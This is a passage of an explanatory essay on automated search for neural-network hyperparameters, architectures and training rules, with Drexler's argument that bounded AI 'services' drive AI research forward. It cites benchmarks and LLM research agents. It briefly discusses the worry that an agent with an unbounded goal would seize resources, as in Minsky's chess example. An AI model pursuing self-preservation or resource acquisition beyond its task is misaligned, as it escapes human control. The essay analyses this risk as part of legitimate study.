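# Automated search for AI architectures, optimizers and algorithms, and whether it works as a set of bounded research services

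## The idea of AI research as a set of services, and the parts of an automated search

Engineers building a modern AI system must decide how to arrange its parts, which rule will adjust it while it learns, how large each adjustment should be, and what code will run it on the chips. For most of the field's history, people made these decisions through experience and trial and error. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, hands some of them to software that proposes many options, tests each one and keeps what scores best. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, trace one branch of AutoML to 1989, when researchers first used a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection, to propose designs for neural networks. This kind of search became a mainstream research topic only in the late 2010s and has since spread to training rules, algorithms and low-level code.

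K. Eric Drexler used a handful of these systems as evidence in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to argue that AI research would speed itself up through many limited tools, and that nobody would need to build a machine that rewrites itself. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford.

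### Drexler's argument

The picture Drexler wanted to replace goes back to 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good observed that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers on the danger mostly imagined this happening inside one agent, a program with its own goals that rewrites itself, becomes more capable, and uses the new capability to rewrite itself again. Drexler kept the idea that AI can be used to build better AI, but dropped the assumption that this happens inside a single agent.

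His case starts from a short deduction. If advances in AI will make it possible to automate, bit by bit, every task that people do, then they will also make it possible to automate the tasks people still do in AI research, up to the whole of AI research.

Drexler argued that AI research does not require a self-rewriting agent, because it consists of loosely coupled tasks, none of which calls for a system that can do everything. These tasks include developing training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), searching for network designs and designing chips. A tool for one task can improve while the others stay the same, and everyone can use what it produces. For instance, a better training algorithm goes into the next version of every tool that learns, possibly including the tool that searches for training algorithms. The technology improves recursively without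 any program altering itself, which Drexler called recursive technology improvement. He thought the existing research community already worked this way, with many loosely connected groups and no centre. He also argued that enclosing the machinery of AI research in a single agent would not make it simpler, and that requiring it to be tightly integrated and autonomous would make it harder to build.

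The deduction is only as strong as its first premise. Drexler said that his model assumes nothing about how fast or in what order tasks are automated, so it would be consistent with AI tools taking over a tenth of research in five years and then making no further progress for fifty. The claim about loose coupling is also empirical, and it would be much weaker if one general system turned out to do all the jobs better than specialised tools. Drexler claimed that progress does not depend on the agents, but he expected someone to build them unless others actively prevented it, and he expected good AI services to make building them easier.

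Drexler calls the limited tools "services", which he defines broadly as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client can be a person or another program. His talk the year before, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), includes the most important condition, which is that a service does what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His favourite example was machine translation. A system may need to know a lot about chemistry or human motives to translate a text well, but its job ends when the translation is done. Some services are agents in the everyday sense, such as a self-driving car, which plans and acts in the world. The feared kind of agent differs because its goals have no limit in time or scope, and it also pursues its own improvement.

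### The examples and the caveat

Drexler's deduction came with no timetable, but he offered several signs that the process had begun. He pointed first to ordinary software toolkits that spare researchers from writing neural-network code by hand. He then named three kinds of automated search and cited a 2017 paper for each.

One was the search for hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training starts. He cited *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), which adjusts the settings of a whole group of networks while they train. Another was the search for gradient-descent rules, the formulas that correct a network as it learns. *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) searched for these formulas using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. For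 network design, he cited *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), which reported an image classifier that was more accurate than the best human designs and needed less computation to run.

Drexler was impressed by these results but didn't exaggerate their importance. In the 2018 talk, he said a senior person at DeepMind had assured him that choosing hyperparameters would require human judgment. He replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" A DeepMind paper then showed software choosing them better than people did. He said network design had crossed a threshold, but that this was "not revolutionizing the world".

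In the written version, Drexler added that automated search requires people to define the search space, the set of options that the software may try. He expected new search spaces, fundamental innovations in network design and training methods, and the definition of the tasks themselves to depend on human insight "for some time to come". In the meantime, he foresaw a more modest gain, with people supplying the ideas and machines testing and combining them much faster. The network-design paper by Zoph and colleagues supports his point about search spaces, because they describe their key contribution as the design of a new search space, which people did.

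### What a search can change

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes a new list to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a score for each possible label.

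Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the network's first answers are bad. A formula called the loss measures how bad the answers are on a batch of examples. The training program then uses calculus to compute a number for each weight, called the gradient, which shows whether the loss rises or falls as that weight increases, and how steeply. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new examples, often millions of times.

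The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes. The simplest one, gradient descent, is a single line:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a new weight of 0.3. A learning rate of 1 gives −1.5, which may well overshoot any good value. More elaborate optimizers also use past gradients, for instance by keeping a running average of them. A search for optimizers looks for a better formula to replace this update rule.

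The learning rate is a typical hyperparameter. Training does not change it unless someone writes a procedure to do so, and a bad value can ruin a run. Other hyperparameters include the number of examples in a batch and the length of training.

The architecture specifies how many layers a network has, what operation each one performs, and which layers feed into which. In the simplest case, the layers form a chain, and each takes its input from the one before. Elsken and colleagues describe more complex designs that people had developed by hand by the late 2010s, with connections that skip layers and small motifs that repeat through the network. Some authors, including Jaderberg and colleagues, count the architecture as another hyperparameter.

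A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular kind of chip. The chip is usually a GPU, a processor first built for computer graphics that does thousands of calculations at once, or a TPU, which Google designed for neural networks. A better kernel produces the same results, apart from rounding, in less time. Training a large network repeats the same few operations an enormous number of times, so a small reduction in one kernel's running time can add up.

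### The search loop

Programs that search for things as different as learning rates, formulas, architectures and kernels share the same structure. Elsken and colleagues divide architecture search into three parts, and the division applies well beyond architectures. The search space is the set of candidates the program may propose. The search strategy is the rule that picks the next candidate to try. The evaluator is the automatic test that scores each candidate. Each score goes back to the strategy, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. In symbols, the program looks for the candidate *a* in a space *A* with the highest score *s*(*a*), and it may compute *s* at most *T* times.

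A small example has all the parts of an automated search. Suppose an engineer wants a learning rate for an image classifier and allows five values: 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Those five values are the search space, and the strategy is to try them all. For each value, the evaluator trains the network from scratch and then measures the percentage of images the network labels correctly in a set not used in training. If the scores are 71, 88, 93, 90 and 10 percent, the search returns 0.01.

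This search already has the weak points of much larger systems. If the best learning rate is 0.03, the search will never find it, because the engineer left it off the list. Elsken and colleagues describe the same trade-off for architectures, where prior knowledge makes the space smaller and the search easier but also introduces a human bias that may exclude designs nobody has thought of.

A cleverer strategy might start in the middle, at 0.01, test the values on either side, and stop because both are worse. That takes three training runs instead of five, but it could miss a second peak further out. The saving hardly matters with five candidates. In the space that Zoph and colleagues searched, a candidate is a list of 40 separate choices, by Elsken and colleagues' count. If each choice had only five options, there would be about 9 × 10²⁷ candidates, too many for any computer to try. Strategies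 for spaces of this size have to balance exploration (trying unfamiliar regions) against exploitation (refining what already works).

Each score in the example requires a full training run, which for a large network can mean days on many chips. Designers of search systems therefore use a proxy, a faster measurement that stands in for the one they care about. They may train for a tenth of the usual time, or train partway and extrapolate the learning curve, which *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (2023) gives as an example of how to avoid full training. A proxy can mislead, however. Small learning rates make slow progress at first, so a search that relies on short runs may reject them in favor of values that they would have beaten in a full run.

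The newest systems follow the same plan as those Drexler cited, but a language model, a network trained on text and code, now writes the candidates, which are whole programs. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of search in nearly the same terms, with candidates, an evaluator, a strategy and a fixed number of evaluations. Its own system also has a language model rewrite the strategy whenever progress stalls. The search space has changed too. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) treats it as all runnable code in principle, but in practice as the code that the language model has learned to regard as plausible. Nobody defined that space by listing the options, which somewhat weakens Drexler's caveat about human-made search spaces. In both papers, the evaluator and the budget still come from outside the search loop.

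### Five tests

These systems share a loop, but that alone does not make them all services in Drexler's sense, and a system that is a service is not necessarily important. Drexler gives no checklist, but we can draw five questions from his text to ask about any of these systems.

One test of whether a search is a service is whether someone else sets its task, since a service by definition has a client. This does not require a person at every step. Drexler distinguished participation, where people act inside the research loop and may slow it down, from guidance, where they set objectives and judge results from outside. A search that runs for a week without intervention still passes the test if its users chose the goal and how to score results.

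The next question is whether time and resources are limited. This matters to Drexler because of a standard worry about agents, that almost any long-term goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. He recalled Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. A task therefore needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow goal, so that acquiring more resources becomes a waste of effort. Drexler regarded designing an AI system for a given task, on given machines and in a reasonably short time, as a bounded task itself.

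An architecture search is also separate from its product, a network that does not contain the search. Drexler valued this separation because people can test a finished, stable product before they use it. He conceded that the line between system and product can blur, and that "self modification" may be the natural name when new code automatically replaces the old version of the program that produced it.

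A system could satisfy all of this and still play no part in recursive improvement, which depends on whether its product helps build the next AI system. Drexler distinguished basic AI technology, such as algorithms, training methods and research tools, from applications in the outside world. A network that sorts holiday photographs is an application, even if a machine designed it. A faster kernel for matrix multiplication can be used directly to train the next model, including models that write kernels.

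The remaining question is how large the gain is over a baseline, the best existing method. Drexler wrote that even narrow search "could greatly accelerate" the testing of human ideas, but he gives no number in the passage with his three examples. If a task takes up a tenth of the time spent on AI research, and software reduces that tenth to nothing, research as a whole runs only about 11 percent faster, because the other nine-tenths take as long as before. A large effect requires automating a task that takes up much of the total, automating many tasks together, or improving a product so widely used that small improvements add up. The computing time used by the search also counts against the gain, since the chips that score thousands of candidates could have been training something else.

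## Searching for hyperparameters and network architectures

Hyperparameter search methods differ mainly in how they reduce the amount of training needed. Grid search, the crudest method, tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Fourteen settings with two values each make 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations.

### Tuning the settings

Random search draws every setting at random from a range and keeps the best result. The number of draws needed to land in a given top fraction of the search space does not depend on how many settings there are. Suppose any configuration in the best 5 percent is good enough. One draw misses that region with probability 0.95. Sixty independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁰, about 0.046, so the chance that at least one lands there is just over 95 percent.

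This guarantee covers only how a configuration ranks against the others in the space, so if almost all of them work well, the best 5 percent may be hardly better than the average. If only one configuration in a thousand is any good, sixty draws will probably miss them all, and the engineer would need about 3,000 draws for the same 95 percent confidence.

Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next run. The program fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. It then ranks the untried configurations, often by their expected improvement:

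EI(x) = E[max(0, s(x) − s*)]

Here s(x) is the unknown score of configuration x, s* is the best score so far, and E is an average over the surrogate's probability distribution for s(x). A configuration can rank high because its predicted score is good, or because the prediction is so uncertain that an excellent score is possible. The program trains a network with the top-ranked configuration, refits the surrogate with the new result, and repeats. In the earlier example, where learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 scored 88, 93 and 90 percent, the program would probably try a value between 0.01 and 0.1, and could find the 0.03 that the engineer left off the list.

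The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a popular variant of Bayesian optimization, splits past trials into good ones and the rest, then favors configurations that resemble the good ones more than the rest. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws configurations from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the draws that scored well.

Successive halving shortens most of the individual runs. It gives many configurations a little training, drops the weakest and trains the rest further. Suppose 256 configurations each train for one epoch, which is one pass through the data. The best 64 continue to 4 epochs, the best 16 of those to 16, the best 4 to 64, and the best one to 256. This takes 1,024 epochs in total, as many as four full runs, while training all 256 configurations fully would take 65,536. ASHA, an asynchronous version, removes the waiting between rounds.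 As soon as a machine is free, ASHA promotes any configuration in the top quarter of those that have reached the same stage, or starts a new one. Both versions can drop a configuration that improves slowly at first but would have finished best.

In the population-based training of Jaderberg and colleagues, which Drexler cited, a group of networks trains in parallel, each with its own settings. At intervals, the method replaces the weights and settings of a network that is doing badly with those of one that is doing well, then changes the settings slightly, for instance by multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2. Training continues from the copied weights instead of starting again. The method produces a schedule, such as a learning rate that falls during training, while the other methods return one fixed value unless someone has written a schedule into the search space. However, it needs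 many networks running at once, and it tends to favor settings that improve performance quickly.

By the late 2010s engineers no longer had to write any of this themselves. Optuna, a free software library, includes TPE and CMA-ES. In January 2018 Google launched Cloud AutoML, a commercial product for automated design and a clear example of a service in Drexler's sense. A customer uploaded labelled pictures and got back a trained image classifier without choosing an architecture or a learning rate.

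### A network that designs networks

Most tuning methods require a fixed list of settings, but a network with twenty layers needs more decisions than one with six. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le of Google Brain avoided this problem by writing each architecture as a string of tokens, which can be any length.

A small recurrent network, called the controller, wrote the string one item at a time, basing each item on those before it. The string described an image classifier built from convolutional layers. These layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture to detect local patterns. For each layer, the controller chose the filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also chose which earlier layers fed into the new one. These choices alone allow about 5 × 10⁵⁸ different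 15-layer networks.

The system then built the network and trained it for 50 epochs on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It measured accuracy on another 5,000 images and cubed the best accuracy from the last five epochs to get the reward. Cubing widens the gap between the scores of good networks, so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.

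Ordinary gradient descent cannot improve the controller, because a filter is either 3 or 5 pixels wide and calculus has nothing to say about the values between. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the rewards and the probabilities with which the controller chose its tokens:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) × (Rₖ − b)

The controller's weights are θ, and J(θ) is its expected reward. The sums run over the *m* networks in a batch and over the tokens *a* in each network's string. P is the probability that the controller gave to a token, Rₖ is the reward of network *k*, and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards. The term ∇ log P is the direction in which to change θ to make a token more likely. If *b* is 0.80, the update makes every token in the network with a reward of 0.86 slightly more likely, and every token in the one with 0.73 less likely.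 A single network's reward doesn't show which of its tokens helped. The method needs many networks because good tokens can be identified only by how often they appear in good designs.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, each on its own GPU. They took the best one, tuned its learning rate and a few other settings with a small grid search, and trained it to the end. It mislabelled 4.47 percent of the test images. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65 percent.

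The best comparable human design, a version of a network called DenseNet, had an error of 3.74 percent, and the searched network was also slightly faster. But the paper's table lists a newer DenseNet with an error of 3.46 percent and about a third fewer weights than the searched network. Zoph and Le called this comparison inexact because the newer DenseNet used a weight-saving trick that the searched network did not. That is a reasonable objection when judging whether the search works, but the most accurate classifier in the table was still a human design.

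The method did better on language. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network repeats for each word, and Zoph and Le tested it on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The best cell it found reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells and did better than random search in the same space. When Zoph and Le replaced the LSTM, the standard hand-designed cell, with the new cell in Google's translation system, translations improved slightly without retuning.

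### From thousands of GPU-days to a few

Few groups could spare 800 GPUs. In the network-design paper that Drexler cited, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues made the problem smaller by searching for a cell, a small block of layers, instead of a whole network. People decided how to stack copies of the cell. There are far fewer possible cells than networks, and a program can search using a short stack and then build a taller one for the real task.

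Even so, the search for the resulting network, NASNet, took 2,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one GPU working for one day), according to figures collected in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019). The search for AmoebaNet replaced the controller with evolution, which makes small random changes to good cells and keeps the ones that score well. It took 3,150 GPU-days.

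Most of this time went into training thousands of networks from scratch and then throwing away their weights. ENAS, short for efficient neural architecture search, kept the weights and shared them among candidates. It builds one large network in which every candidate is a path. Two candidates with the same filter in the same place use the same weights there. After some training of the large network, ENAS can score a candidate by switching on its path and testing it on held-out images, with no further training. Li and Talwalkar estimate that judging one CIFAR-10 candidate takes about four GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and less than a minute with shared weights. Scores from shared weights are the least reliable of the three, because weights that serve thousands of candidates suit none of them perfectly.

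DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, stopped sampling candidates one at a time. Where other methods choose one operation for each connection in the cell, DARTS runs all the options and takes a weighted average of their outputs. Each operation has an adjustable number α, and its share of the average is exp(α) divided by the sum of exp(α) over all the options. Three operations with α values of 1, 0 and 0 would get shares of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. This continuous relaxation replaces an either-or choice with numbers that can change gradually, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture just as it adjusts the weights. The full problem has two levels:

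minimize over α: L_val(w*(α), α)

where w*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α)

Here w is the network's weights, L_train is the loss on the training images and L_val is the loss on held-out images. The inner line gives the best weights for a given architecture, and the outer line selects the architecture whose best weights do well on the held-out images. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) compares this kind of problem to that of a manufacturer who sets a wholesale price while anticipating how much a retailer will order.

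Solving this problem exactly would mean retraining the network after every small change to α. DARTS approximates the solution by alternating between a step that improves the weights and a step that improves α. Its more accurate "second-order" form also uses one training step to estimate how the weights would respond to a new α. At the end, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

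The table gives Li and Talwalkar's figures for these systems, along with their own random searches.

| System | How it chose | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS (second order) | Gradient descent, shared weights | 5 | 2.76% |
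| Random search | Early stopping (ASHA) | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search | Shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

DARTS lost about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of accuracy and reduced compute by a factor of 400 or more. The compute figure for ENAS is less certain because it covers a single search. In the DARTS paper, repeating ENAS with several searches and choosing the best result took 6 GPU-days. The error listed for ENAS is also a best result, while the other errors in the table are averages.

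These errors cannot be compared directly with the 3.65 percent of 2016, because the later networks all used extra training techniques, such as blanking out part of each training image, that lower the error of almost any design. Hand-designed networks also remained competitive with searched ones. Li and Talwalkar list one, PyramidNet, at 2.31 percent, although it had about eight times as many weights as NASNet-A.

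### Random search as a rival

Random search's strong results in that table are surprising partly because earlier papers had hardly tried it. The ENAS paper compared its method with one random architecture, and the DARTS paper with 24. Li and Talwalkar ran random search with early stopping for nine GPU-days, close to the ten they used for their own run of DARTS, and evaluated more than 700 architectures.

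Li and Talwalkar trained the winning network from their random search ten times, each from a different random starting point. The best of the ten had an error of 2.85 percent, just below the 2.89 percent published for ENAS, but the average was 3.03 percent, clearly worse than DARTS. Random search with shared weights came closer to DARTS, averaging 2.85 percent, though the average rose to 2.92 percent when they ran the whole search six times. Random search therefore roughly matched ENAS and trailed DARTS by a tenth or two of a percentage point.

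The Penn Treebank results were less favorable to architecture search. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce ENAS's published perplexity of 56.3. A standard LSTM reached the same perplexity after ASHA tuned its hyperparameters, without changes to its cell. Another LSTM, to which people had added a better output layer, reached 54.4 and beat every searched cell in the comparison.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods published at three leading conferences since 2018. They could not exactly reproduce any of them, because each lacked some of the code, the random seeds or a record of how its developers had tuned the final network. Failing this strict standard does not make a result wrong. Their rerun of DARTS gave an average error of 2.78 percent, almost the same as the published 2.76.

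The same rerun showed that short training can be a misleading proxy for longer training. DARTS runs four separate searches, trains each resulting network for 100 epochs, and keeps the best one. In the rerun, that network was the worst of the four after 600 epochs.

In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2020) ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each result with the average of architectures drawn at random from the same search space. Many of the methods struggled to beat that average by a significant margin. In the DARTS space, the accuracies of different architectures were so close that changing the random seed alone could change their ranking. The training tricks mattered more than the choice of architecture, and the overall layout, which people had fixed in advance, mattered more than the operations the search selected.

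The evidence for clever strategies is stronger in NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark that Ying, Klein and colleagues released in 2019. They trained all of the roughly 423,000 distinct cells on CIFAR-10 and recorded the results, so anyone can test a strategy by looking up scores instead of training networks, and can see how far it ends up from the true best. Evolution and the better Bayesian methods matched random search's final result in about a fifth of the time and then kept improving. Random search stayed well short of the best cell, as expected, since 1,000 random draws have about a 0.2 percent chance of including it. The gap in accuracy, though, was only a fraction of a percentage point.

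The people who designed the DARTS space allowed only operations that already worked well and fixed the way cells were stacked, which removed most of the bad networks before any search began. In a space like that, a network from the best 5 percent is almost as good as the very best, and sixty random draws will probably find one. A good search strategy finds one sooner and ends with a slightly better network, which makes it worth using when each run takes a lot of compute or the last tenth of a percent matters. Much of what early papers credited to their search strategies was the work of the people who designed the search space.

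### Agents that tune training runs

Work on dedicated architecture search continues. A June 2026 review by Shukla and colleagues found that methods built on the two-level formulation generally beat those that sample candidates in accuracy and efficiency. But much of the attention has moved to language models that edit training code directly. These models can draw on what people have written about training neural networks, whereas TPE and CMA-ES start with only a list of ranges.

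The best-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). It gives an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, a short program that trains a small language model on one GPU. The agent may change anything in the file that contains the architecture, optimizer and training loop, but it may not change the file that prepares the data and measures the result. Each experiment trains for exactly five minutes, which allows about 100 experiments in a night. The agent keeps its change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The human researcher edits only a page of plain-language instructions.

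*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent conducted 700 experiments in one two-day run and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied them to a larger model. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 percent, according to the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, his larger training project. Six days earlier, the record had fallen from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because Karpathy switched to a different training dataset that a contributor had found. That one human suggestion saved more time than the agent's 20 changes combined. The agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made this switch, because the data lies outside the file it may edit.

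Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared language models with classical algorithms on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from his training file and ran each of nine methods three times, with 24 hours of GPU time per run. TPE, an algorithm from 2011, lowered the score from 0.991 bits per byte to 0.9768 on average. An agent free to edit the code reached 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models available. The difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the two methods tied. The comparison did not count the time the language model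 spent generating its answers.

Language models did worse when Ferreira and colleagues confined them to the 14 settings. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, reached only 0.9904, which was worse than random search's 0.9873. Some of the other methods built on this model kept proposing networks too big for the GPU's memory. In two of them, 48 and 61 percent of trials crashed for this reason, about as many as in random search, even though the model was shown every earlier failure. Only 11 percent of TPE's trials crashed this way.

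The best method in the study was a hybrid. CMA-ES proposed every configuration, and in 30 percent of trials a language model received the proposal, along with the algorithm's internal state, and could override it. In one case, the model changed a proposed batch size of 61 to 64, which suits GPU hardware better. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid reached 0.9739. Giving the language model more control could worsen the results. When Qwen3.5-27B chose 80 percent of the configurations, the result was worse than random search.

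*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) similarly reports that an agent worked well as the source of new proposals, but that CMA-ES did slightly better on average on continuous settings. It did so by finding unusual combinations that the language model would not have suggested.

In July, agents outperformed classical methods on average in a different test. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tuning tasks built from published machine-learning projects and allows five trials on each. A score of 0 means no better than the starting configuration, and 1 means matching the project's reported result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305, while the best classical method, a relative of ASHA that adds Bayesian optimization, scored 0.018. Both agents did worse than random search on the language-processing tasks.

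This benchmark's rules favor language models. Five trials give a statistical method very little data, so prior knowledge matters a lot. Huai and colleagues also scored the last trial instead of the best one. This makes random search's score depend on a single random draw and removes its main advantage, which is that the user keeps the best result. The study shows that a good model can make sensible guesses within a few trials. Ferreira and colleagues allowed around 300 trials or more, which was enough for the classical methods to catch up.

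The newest results are stronger evidence that agents can beat classical methods. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) extended Karpathy's setup to nine goals, such as making the model smaller or training it faster, while keeping its predictions above a minimum quality. Each search could run 100 experiments. With Claude Opus 5, all six agent systems beat TPE on all nine goals, often by a wide margin. TPE cut the model from 50.3 million weights to 26.4 million, and the agents cut it to between 13.2 and 17.8 million. The time needed to reach the target quality fell from 600 seconds to 510 with TPE and to between 210 and 270 with the agents.

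TPE could change only preset hyperparameters in this contest, while the agents could rewrite the program. That freedom is plainly an advantage for some of the goals. For instance, the smallest models reused the same layers several times, which nobody had put on TPE's list of settings. So we can't tell from this result whether language models are better at searching or just had a better space to search in. That hardly matters to an engineer who wants a smaller model, because listing every such idea as a setting would have been most of the work.

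Elaborate search strategies again helped less than one might expect. Chen and colleagues tested a simple method that keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts any improvement. It came second overall with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several systems that used evolving populations or trees of hypotheses.

Amazon already uses an agent of this kind to speed up the later stages of training for models behind its advertising products (*ATTUNE*, 2026). The agent changes the settings of the training software, runs a short benchmark and keeps the fastest version, while a separate program blocks any change known to alter what the model learns. On three production models, it made training 1.7 times as fast on average. It also beat Bayesian optimization and random search on the same budget of GPU-hours. The gains were smaller, at 7 to 26 percent, on training recipes that NVIDIA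 had published as benchmarks, probably because experts had already tuned them.

Short runs can mislead agents just as they misled earlier searches. Chen and colleagues took six of the winning programs from their ten-minute experiments and trained them for an hour. When trained for longer than the search had allowed, one needed 43 percent less data than the original program to reach a given quality. It stayed ahead until about the 51st minute, when the original overtook it and went on to finish at 0.9295 bits per byte, against 0.9478 for the agent's program. The agent had set the learning rate to fall to almost nothing by the 27th minute, which did no harm in a ten-minute test. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent the ideas from all the searches and let it run hour-long experiments, it produced a model of the original size that reached 0.9112.

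## Architecture search in language models

The small language models that these agents tuned are transformers, like nearly all large ones. Researchers at Google designed the transformer by hand in 2017. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part updates each token using information from the tokens before it. For every token, it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and averages those tokens' values, giving the closest matches the most weight. The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

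Searches for a better transformer have changed its design very little. Search has been more useful for shrinking a trained model to fit a particular chip.

### Attempts to evolve a better transformer

The Evolved Transformer of 2019 came from an evolutionary search that started with copies of the original transformer. It did poorly in an independent test, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and trained each version with the same data and settings. The plain transformer finished with a loss of 1.838, while the Evolved Transformer finished at 1.863 and completed 12 percent fewer training steps per second. The Evolved Transformer translated English into German about as well as the plain version and did slightly better on a language-understanding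 test, but it was much worse at summarizing articles.

Most of the human-designed changes failed too. Those that helped were mostly small, or added parameters or computation, or had been developed in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspected that many published gains depend on details of the surrounding code. Fixed settings may have put some designs at a disadvantage, so they retuned one of the human designs, but none of the 25 configurations they tried matched the plain transformer. They retuned only that design, and the Evolved Transformer might have responded better.

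In *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) gave evolutionary search much more freedom. Their candidates were programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. This freedom made most candidates useless. Seventy-eight percent of random programs as long as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the search had to start from copies of the transformer.

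The evaluator gave every candidate the same computing time and then measured its perplexity. A change that slowed each training step could still win if the model learned enough more per step to compensate. The goal was to find the best model after 24 hours of training on a TPU. As a proxy, the evaluator used seven hours of training and stopped weak candidates earlier, which cut the average test to 1.1 hours. With about 25,000 candidates, the search still took roughly 27,500 chip-hours, or about three years on one chip.

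Two changes produced most of the gain. First, Primer squares the output of ReLU, the activation function in the original transformer's feed-forward layers. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so after squaring, 3 becomes 9 and −3 becomes 0. Second, Primer mixes each token's queries, keys and values with those of the two tokens before it. The winning program also contained useless steps, including one that multiplied numbers by −1.12.

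So and colleagues reported that Primer needed 4.2 times less compute than T5, an earlier Google transformer, to reach the same perplexity in a model with 537 million parameters (weights). But adding three newer parts to T5 achieved most of this saving. The original T5 took 15,700 chip-hours, the updated T5 took 4,600, and Primer took 3,800. Primer's advantage over the updated T5 grew with longer training. Primer reached the updated T5's final perplexity in 8,300 chip-hours, compared with 16,500 for the updated T5 itself. At that rate, within four large training runs Primer would have saved as much compute as the search used.

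Squared ReLU has held up fairly well. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 changes to a modern transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. Squared ReLU raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48.3 to 48.8 percent. That could be luck, because even if none of the 19 changes made any difference, there would be about a 30 percent chance of at least one gap that large. Only two changes passed a test that allows for this, and one of them made training break down at 3 billion parameters. NVIDIA had already chosen squared ReLU for the models in *Nemotron-H* (2025), which have 8 and 56 billion parameters, and cited the Primer team for it.

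### Swish, an activation function found twice

One of the three newer parts in the stronger T5 also came from an automated search. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for a replacement for ReLU and settled on a function they called Swish:

Swish(x) = x × sigmoid(βx)

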